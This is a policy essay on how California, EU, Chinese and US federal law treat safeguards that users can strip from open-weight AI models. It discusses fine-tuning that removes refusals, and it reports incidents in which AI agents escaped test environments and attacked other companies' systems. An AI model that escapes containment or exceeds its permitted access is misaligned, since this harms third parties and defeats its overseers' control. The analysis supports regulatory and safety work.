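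Once someone strips the safeguards from a model and shares it, anyone can copy it, whereas a burglar has to break into each safe separately. So the test budget should match that of the most capable person likely to strip a model and share it, not the typical user. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars. At $3 an hour, a million dollars pays for about 330,000 hours on one chip, roughly ten thousand times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. None of these safeguards has passed a test of that size.

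## Laws that ask for lasting safeguards: California, the European Union and China

A law can require an AI developer to achieve a result, make an effort or disclose information. It might forbid publishing a model whose safeguards users can remove, require reasonable care to make removal difficult, or require only that the developer publish its safety plans and test results. The provider of a hosted model can usually meet all three requirements. Nobody knows how to guarantee that users can't remove safeguards from an open-weight model, so a developer's freedom to publish a capable one depends largely on which kind of requirement legislators choose.

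### SB 1047 and reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came close to a safeguard mandate for the largest models. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

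Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to build in appropriate safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million or $30 million, before any damages.

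Reasonable care is a duty to make an adequate effort. A court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer with weak safeguards could have argued that they were normal for the industry, though under the bill that comparison alone would not have settled the question.

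The duty would have extended to some altered copies. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new model and taken on the duties for it. Below that level, the drafters evidently meant the original developer to remain responsible, including in cases like the $200 fine-tuning that undid Llama 2's safety training. The developer would also have had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, which the bill listed.

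The definition of a derivative was poorly drafted, though. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, which would leave out nearly every copy fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The drafters presumably meant the opposite. A court might still have held the developer responsible for releasing the original.

A developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of training and of copies it controlled. A duty on cloud companies would have covered some of the other copies. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud company would have had to identify the customer and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using to train or run models.

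### Amendments, allies and the veto

Legislators amended the bill five times between 5 June and 22 August 2024, according to LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Several changes responded to concerns from people who develop or use open models. In June, legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and defined when someone who fine-tuned a model took over responsibility for it. In August, they replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. The final bill also reserved one of nine seats on a new supervisory board for a member of the open-source community.

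Despite these changes, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that the bill still needed work to avoid harming open-source developers. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), published as the bill went to the governor, still warned of serious harm to open-source AI. In *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, Meyer and Tsang (2024) of the law firm Fenwick asked what "control" means once a model is public, and what counts as adequate protection against unsafe modification of a model that people are supposed to modify. The worry about control seems overstated, since a developer does not control a downloaded file in any ordinary sense. The second worry was more serious, because no accepted test of adequate protection existed.

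OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford. Fortune (2024) reported Li's view that the bill would harm American innovation, and noted that her AI company had raised $230 million. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic gave it qualified support, saying that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but that parts of it were "concerning or ambiguous" (quoted in West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024).

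Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used its model and would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He did not mention open models, so the veto is poor evidence that their defenders persuaded him.

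OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out the following year, supports Newsom's point about size. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 2.1 million hours of training come to no more than about

2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations

The real figure was probably less than half of that, because chips rarely run at full speed. At $3 an hour, the training would have cost about $6 million. One of the best open-weight models of 2025 would therefore have fallen far below both of the bill's thresholds. But lowering the thresholds would have brought in universities and small companies, and Newsom also wanted to protect innovation, so his two main objections called for opposite changes to the bill.

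### Watermarks that are hard to remove

In the same session, legislators considered a narrower safeguard. AB 3211, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), would have required AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio to mark their output as synthetic. An early version required "maximally indelible" watermarks and expressly mentioned providers that use open-source licences, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. By August the bill required marks that were "difficult to remove". It set no minimum size for providers, so it covered a volunteer who gave away an image generator as well as a large company. It would have let sites host a generator only if the generator allowed its provider, as far as possible, to add such marks.

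A watermark can be hard to remove from an image even when it is easy to remove from the program that generates the image. In some open image generators, separate code adds the watermark after the model has produced the image, and a user can delete that code. Researchers have also trained models to produce watermarked images directly, but more training can undo this. Since AB 3211 would have required only that the watermark be hard to remove from the content, a developer might have complied by shipping a generator with a robust watermark switched on. The Senate set the bill aside on 31 August 2024 without a final vote.

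A similar duty became law that year in the California AI Transparency Act, which requires a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. At first the act covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) gives the text of an amendment that extended it to sites where people download model weights. From 1 January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a generator that omits the disclosures.

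SB 1000, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, removed the million-user threshold. According to the text CalMatters (2026) published, the act now applies to anyone who produces a generator that is publicly accessible in California. Together with the rule for hosting sites, this could affect a student who posts a modified image model. Much depends on the word "knowingly", and on whether a court thinks a lasting disclosure is technically feasible when the user has the weights. The most sensible reading is that the developer must publish the generator with marking switched on, but is not responsible if a user removes the marking.

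The 2024 act also made developers revoke the licence of anyone they knew had removed the marking feature. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are meant to be permanent. Kühn (2026), of the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that they had misunderstood how such licences work, and that the models in question were not free software anyway. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, wanted to keep licence termination. It argued that if only some AI content carries marks, the public will learn that the marks are unreliable.

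Under a compromise reached by legislators, a developer who learns that an identifiable licensee has broken the marking feature now has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it does neither, the developer must tell the attorney general. The developer has no duty to monitor licensees. This procedure could work for a business customer with a name and address, but hardly for someone who downloaded a file anonymously.

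Other laws that Newsom signed the same day put duties on people who can carry them out. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks, which applies to the person who removes the mark. It also lists a requirement that companies making synthetic DNA verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out. That check works the same way whether a would-be attacker got help from a hosted model, an open one or a textbook.

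### From care to disclosure

In 2025 Wiener returned with SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the legislature's digest on GovBuddy. They must also report their risk assessments and protect whistleblowers. The requirements start on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that the law defines catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and that New York has passed a similar law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes safety and liability provisions that were removed from the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

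SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not prescribe how safe a model must be or how long its safeguards must last. The framework it requires must describe how the developer protects *unreleased* weights from theft, so the law does not treat deliberate publication as a security failure. A company could say in its framework that users can remove its model's refusals, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and publish the weights. The public could at least compare the company's conduct with its plan. But gpt-oss-120b also falls below the compute threshold, so a developer can publish an important open model without the law requiring an explanation.

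### The age-signal amendment

In a case unrelated to AI, California legislators matched a duty more closely to what developers actually control. The Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system makers to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, then send apps a signal with the user's age bracket. Apple and Microsoft can do this because they run the accounts. Volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no central accounts, and users can change the code.

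AB 1856, an amendment that became law on 10 September 2026, excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it (CalMatters, 2026). The digital rights group EFF called the change a welcome relief for open-source developers, though it still opposed the age checks. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, says that Colorado took a similar approach. He argues that regulation should match open developers' duties to what they know and control, rather than exempting them altogether.

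That principle works well here because the exemption leaves most children covered. They use phones and computers with operating systems from a few large companies, which still have to send the signal. An equivalent exemption for open-weight AI would remove the duty from the models whose safeguards are easiest to strip. The amendment also uses the licence as an imperfect proxy for control, since a large company could run central accounts for an operating system with an open licence. For open-weight AI, matching duties to control would mean placing the developer's duties before release.

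### The European Union's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for most open models, but not for the most capable ones. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. They also need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. A provider that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies.

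The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely. A licence that limits who may use the model does not qualify under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. Meta's Llama licences, which require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, would probably not qualify.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Meyer and Tsang point out that the EU's figure already covered some leading models in 2024, while California's covered only future ones. By the calculation above, gpt-oss-120b probably stays below it. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion training tokens. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per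 token, training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The same estimate puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, at about 3.8 × 10^25. The presumption therefore covers Llama 3.1 405B but not gpt-oss-120b, which is newer and does better on most reasoning tests. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, so a developer whose model is below the threshold can't be sure of staying exempt.

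The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are open.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, for models with systemic risk, asks developers to make their safeguards robust enough under attack, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they plan to release and distribute the model. The Code lists filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and releasing it in stages as possible safeguards.

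Publishing a model's weights lets anyone attempt fine-tuning attacks, so taking account of the release plan more naturally means that the safeguards have to withstand more, or that the model has to be safe without them. An open-weight developer might argue instead that it means expecting less of safeguards the developer can't maintain.

Under the Code, a developer also defines in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and goes ahead only if the model stays within it. This seems to require a result, although the developer chooses much of the standard. A developer can comply if its tests show that the model would pose an acceptable risk even after an attacker had removed its refusals. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss was a test of this kind. If the model would be too dangerous without its refusals, the developer needs safeguards that last. The experiments with data filtering offer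 some hope of this for biological risks, but for hacking risks the developer would probably have to keep the weights private.

Some other parts of the Code fit open models better. Developers must protect the weights from theft only until they publish them. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code states that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use their models.

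The signatories the Commission listed in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, which publishes many of its models. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey the act and convince the Commission in some other way that it complies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

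The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An open-weight developer could obey a recall order only in part, by taking down its download page and asking hosting sites to remove the model.

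The most prominent cases so far do not involve open weights. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after both disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests. The companies were responsible for the systems those agents ran on, so the investigations may not clarify how well safeguards in open-weight models must withstand fine-tuning.

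The act applies to a Chinese developer as it does to any other that offers a model in the EU. A Chinese developer whose model poses systemic risk must also appoint a representative there, even if the weights are open. These rules are hard to enforce against a developer that only posts free weights, because it has much less to lose from a fine or a sales ban than a company with European customers, such as one that sells access to a hosted version of its model. The Commission could still press European businesses and hosting sites to drop the model. Providers of models released before August 2025, including open ones, have until August 2027 to comply.

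The EU's AI Act also requires synthetic content to carry machine-readable marks that are robust as far as technically feasible. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of a working group on the EU's marking code describe the European rules as aligned with California's. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover the marking requirement, so the developer of an open image generator faces much the same problem in Europe as in California.

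### China regulates the service

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, from 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, whether the underlying model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues observe that the measures concentrate on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights, and pay less attention to the dangers particular to advanced models. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese company that runs a chatbot therefore has duties for the chatbot, but the measures do not require the weights it publishes to resist fine-tuning.

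TC260-003, a technical standard from 2024, sets unusually exact targets for these services. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The standard requires a result, but assessors measure it with the safeguards in place, so a pass doesn't show that the refusals would last. Many of the forbidden questions also concern politics, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a model would help with a biological attack.

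China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and it forbids removing them maliciously or supplying tools to do so. A government-backed safety framework published that month lists misuse of open models among its concerns, but it is guidance without penalties. The risk framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI is also voluntary. Chinese law appears to require no lasting safeguards, so an American who downloads a Chinese model gets only those its developer chose to include.

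### Which duties a developer can meet

| Law | What it demands | What an open-weight developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Effort, with a ban on release at unreasonable risk | Publish if the model is safe enough with its safeguards removed; otherwise keep the weights private |
| AB 3211 (never passed) and the California AI Transparency Act | Result: marks that are hard to remove, in the act only where feasible | Switch marking on by default, but not stop users from disabling it |
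| SB 53 | Disclosure, and following one's own framework | Comply |
| AI Act, below systemic risk | Mainly disclosure | Comply, with fewer documents to prepare |
| AI Act and Code, systemic risk | Effort, with a risk limit that the developer helps to set | Much the same as under SB 1047 |
| Chinese service rules | Result, measured on the running service | Comply for its own service, with no duty to make published safeguards last |

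A duty of effort is stricter than it sounds if the developer has to account for what attackers can do to its model. If the model is dangerous enough, the only reasonable effort may be to withhold the weights, while a weaker model may need no lasting safeguard at all. The hard cases are in between, where a safeguard that takes an attacker a few weeks and some specialist data to remove might reduce the risk enough to justify release. A court could consider such a safeguard under a standard of reasonable care, whereas a rule that safeguards must be impossible to remove would forbid the release.

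A developer may also argue that publishing its model adds little risk because people can already download a similar one from abroad. SB 1047 would have limited this defence. It excluded harm from information that ordinary people could reasonably get in public, but only if they could get it from a source other than a covered model. A large Chinese model would have been covered if its training passed the thresholds, so an American developer could not have qualified for the exclusion by showing that the Chinese model gave the same answers. The developer could still have argued that its release did not make the risk unreasonable.

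## The dispute in Washington in 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet. It had asked how much danger open weights added beyond hosted models and other existing tools, and found too little evidence to decide. Its advice to gather evidence first put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions, but the agency also assumed that officials would keep testing the models.

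### Voluntary tests and an escaped model

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the order to 3 June and reports that it required a framework for testing advanced models before release, in which companies would take part voluntarily.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the bill would override some state laws, and that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. LawAI notes that the draft would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, and put it in charge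 of a system of private auditors.

The Commerce Department then issued its export order to Anthropic on 12 June. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, saw it as proof that the government lacked proper emergency powers. He complained that officials had improvised with a trade law that gave them no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Mitchell. On 23 July Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to his office, Lieu said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, and could even resist human intervention.

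The incident probably did not inspire Lieu and Moran's bill, but it helped by making people want one. The draft is date-stamped 13 July, the last day of the hacking and apparently before the public knew about it.

OpenAI was running the escaped models itself, so a legal duty to be able to shut them down at least made sense. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

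### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

Open weights became a political issue that month for a different reason. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Other reports suggested that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

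On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called distillation theft and said the government could punish it with sanctions. Officials suspected that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Masnick (2026) doubted this in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* because Fable 5 had been available only briefly, and the export order had taken it offline for part of that time. The short availability makes extensive copying from Fable 5 less likely, but Moonshot could still have used earlier American models.

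On 24 July Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, published an open letter in defence of open weights. Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed it. The letter argued that when many organisations can adapt and run advanced models, developers have to compete with one another, and so do the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. According to the letter, prices then fall and the gains from AI are "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". It added that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

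According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the letter also claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. The economic argument is strong, and even Amodei accepted most of it. But it is an argument against a general ban on open models, and it doesn't show that every model is safe to publish.

Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend. That left Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

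### Anthropic's reply

Amodei answered on Monday 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, who are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger did not depend on whether anyone published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His second fear was that people would use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models would not behave as their developers intended. He thought open-weight models could be riskier in these respects, because developers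 can't easily monitor or withdraw them.

Amodei proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest.

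Amodei rejected both of the letter's safety claims as assumptions. In biology, he thought attackers might have a large advantage, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it took years to organise. But he wanted tests to settle such questions, a position fairly close to NTIA's 2024 recommendation. NTIA, however, expected the government to gather evidence while developers kept publishing, whereas Amodei wanted that evidence before each release.

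A rule that treats open and closed models alike would affect them differently. If a hosted model fails a test, its provider can add protections around the model and retest it, but the developer of an open-weight model has to remove the danger from the weights or not publish them. Amodei cited modular training, which AE Studio and Anthropic developed, as one promising way to do this, but nobody has shown that it works on a model as large as Kimi K3.

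Much would also depend on which version the testers examined. As OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss showed, refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Testing with the refusals removed would be much more informative, but requiring models to pass such a test could, for some capable models, amount to the ban that Amodei said he didn't want.

Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, made a version of this charge two days later. He wrote in his headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He pointed out that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model and thought restrictions would lead developers around the world to build on Chinese models. He compared open weights to Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet runs on. He also rejected the campaign against distillation, because American companies had trained their own models on other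 people's work, including pirated books in Anthropic's case.

Masnick has a good point about the economics, and Anthropic has a commercial interest, but we can't judge whether a rule is wise by whether a company benefits from it. "Everything" is also an exaggeration, because Amodei's proposal would not apply to weaker models, and many businesses mainly want a cheap model they can adapt. The two men disagree most about the strongest open models, which Masnick sees as the infrastructure of the next generation of software and Amodei thinks could help someone make a bioweapon.

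### The August exemption

On 4 August administration officials described the testing framework to AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework exempted open-weight models, but Mitchell's sources said the government was considering whether to include them later. Supporters and opponents of regulation complained that the framework was secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the tests might need to be classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

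The week before, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Bessent and the commerce secretary. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. That is plausible given the timing, but hard to confirm because of the secrecy.

The exemption is hard to reconcile with NTIA's advice to gather evidence. The government can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help, and CAISI has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the government can do this only once everyone else can download the model too. By exempting open-weight models, the administration gave up early testing where it matters most, because nobody can recall these models after release.

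MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agreed with the industry that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he did not think this exempted them from review. His best example was Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. An outside testing company's setup error let the model reach the internet during a security test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing them would be an odd reason to stop checking whether the model attacks other people's computers.

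This argument holds even if users can remove every safeguard, because it concerns accidents in ordinary use. Most people who download a model will not retrain it to be dangerous, and they benefit if its developer has fixed a tendency to break into computer systems. MacCarthy adds that Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, according to security researchers, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

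He is less convincing about deliberate misuse. He acknowledges that people can remove an open model's safeguards, in some cases within minutes, and cites a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who got a Chinese model with its safeguards removed to answer a question about making poliovirus. He argues that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. But providers can police their own fine-tuning services, and distillation produces a separate and usually weaker model.

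MacCarthy also wants the government to be able to ban an open model that fails its review. The government could order Hugging Face to remove the model and cloud companies not to run it, which would deter most businesses and casual users. He compares this to bans on guns and on child sexual abuse material. Abuse material is the closer comparison because it also consists of files that people can copy for free. It still circulates in enormous quantities although most countries ban it. Banning it is still worthwhile because each copy does harm, so reducing the number of copies reduces the harm. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, a single copy in the wrong hands might be enough to cause one.

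He suggests requiring foreign developers to undergo a safety review before selling in the United States, which would also give American negotiators something to offer China. Like the EU's fines, this requirement might influence a Chinese company that wants customers for its hosted service, but it would hardly influence one that only gives away weights.

### Paying companies to publish

Some people wanted the government to encourage American open-weight models. In September, as Trump received the Chinese president in Washington, Hedlin argued that the United States would leave the field to China unless it made safer open-weight models a national priority.

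The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a condition on the antitrust safe harbor that the leading AI companies were asking Congress for. The safe harbor would protect the companies from competition law when they cooperated against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, a company that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation.

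The think tank wanted a schedule because American companies release open models irregularly, so their customers can't plan around them. It noted that tests had found Chinese models much easier to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards than American ones. Better American models might therefore make ordinary businesses safer, but they would do little to stop a deliberate attacker.

This plan is nearly the reverse of a safeguard mandate, since the company promises to publish and gets something in return. Evaluators would still have to determine what happens when someone removes the safeguards. A fixed schedule could also put pressure on them, because the company would want its model to pass by the promised release date. The plan would work best for models somewhat behind the frontier, which companies have had longer to test and which add less to what attackers can already do.

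### What the bills would require

Congress had passed none of the main bills by early December 2026. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so any that do not pass by 3 January must be reintroduced. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the clearest of them on open weights, because its definitions exclude most open-weight developers.

The bill covers AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. At $3 an hour per chip, that is about 33 million chip-hours, or 16 times what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. A company is covered only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service, programming interface or "similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A covered company must be able to stop the model, cut off users and suspend risky accounts. Penalties could reach $2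 million a day for violations, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

A developer that only publishes weights would probably have no obligations, because a download is not much like a hosted service and free downloads earn little. A cloud company that made enough money from running someone else's open model could be covered, but it could switch off only its own copies. The homeland security secretary would update the definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make their weights available. A future secretary could use these updates to cover open-weight developers or explicitly exempt them.

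The bill lets the government issue an emergency order after a "covered incident", but excludes events that occur during "structured testing". That exclusion might cover the case in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, which seems the better reading, but Congress would be wise to clarify the wording.

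The FRONTIER Act came from one part of the June draft, and Obernolte introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes its main requirements as independent audits and transparency reports for large developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the duties would increase with the developer's size and that the bill would set national standards to avoid differing state rules.

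*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, explains that this version would have created a public register of large developers and made them disclose their owners. They would also have had to report critical safety incidents, including unauthorised access to weights and loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. Publishing weights authorises access to them, so developers would presumably not have had to report an open release as unauthorised access.

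Lawmakers then moved towards stronger powers. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also to override state AI laws. The same week, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, called for independent monitors inside AI companies. He later introduced the MONITOR Act.

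In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder for the government than before. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company promised to revise the draft after safety advocates protested.

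By early December there were three competing bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the June and September drafts, none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

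The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The bill's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs as calling the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

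| Bill | Main requirement | What it would mean for a developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to slow or shut down a model | Probably nothing, unless it also runs a large hosted service |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluation, with a government power to block | Possible blocking before release, but no federal safety standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | No publication of an advanced model without permission |
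| SAFE AI Act draft | Government testing and safety standards | Standards to meet before publication, and a possible veto |

The Kill Switch Act does not require safeguards to resist tampering, and Hashim and colleagues describe no such requirement in the other three bills. These bills rely on shutdown, testing or approval. A regulator could still create the requirement in practice by refusing to approve an open-weight model unless its safeguards survived fine-tuning. The SAFE draft's standards could have the same effect. In either case, officials would have to choose the test because Congress had not specified one.

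Hashim and colleagues describe only one of the three, MONITOR, as a full licensing scheme. But the SAFE draft might feel much the same to a developer about to publish a very capable model, who would have to meet government standards and could face a veto.

The SAFE draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. This most naturally describes an agent that acts in unintended ways, as OpenAI's did in July, and does not obviously cover a model that does what a criminal fine-tuned it to do. If a customer's harmless fine-tuning accidentally made a model attack someone, a court would have to determine whether the law held the customer or the original developer responsible. SB 1047's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was an attempt to settle this question.

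The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has proposed a much broader liability rule. A frontier developer would have to pay for any catastrophic harm its model caused, even if the victims could not prove that the model was defective. If several frontier developers had worked on the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. The institute says that open-weight releases "carry responsibility" too. Such a rule would give developers a strong reason to make safeguards last without telling them how. But the damage from a pandemic could far exceed what any company could pay, so the threat of liability would deter developers less than it should.

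Timing is a weakness of the SAFE draft. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap held, open models would pass the level of today's best closed models well before those measures took effect, and anything developers published in the meantime would stay public.

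Without waiting for Congress, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's existing approach into law. MacCarthy had already called the August framework voluntary in name only, because a company that refused to cooperate might face export controls.

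### Old and new alliances

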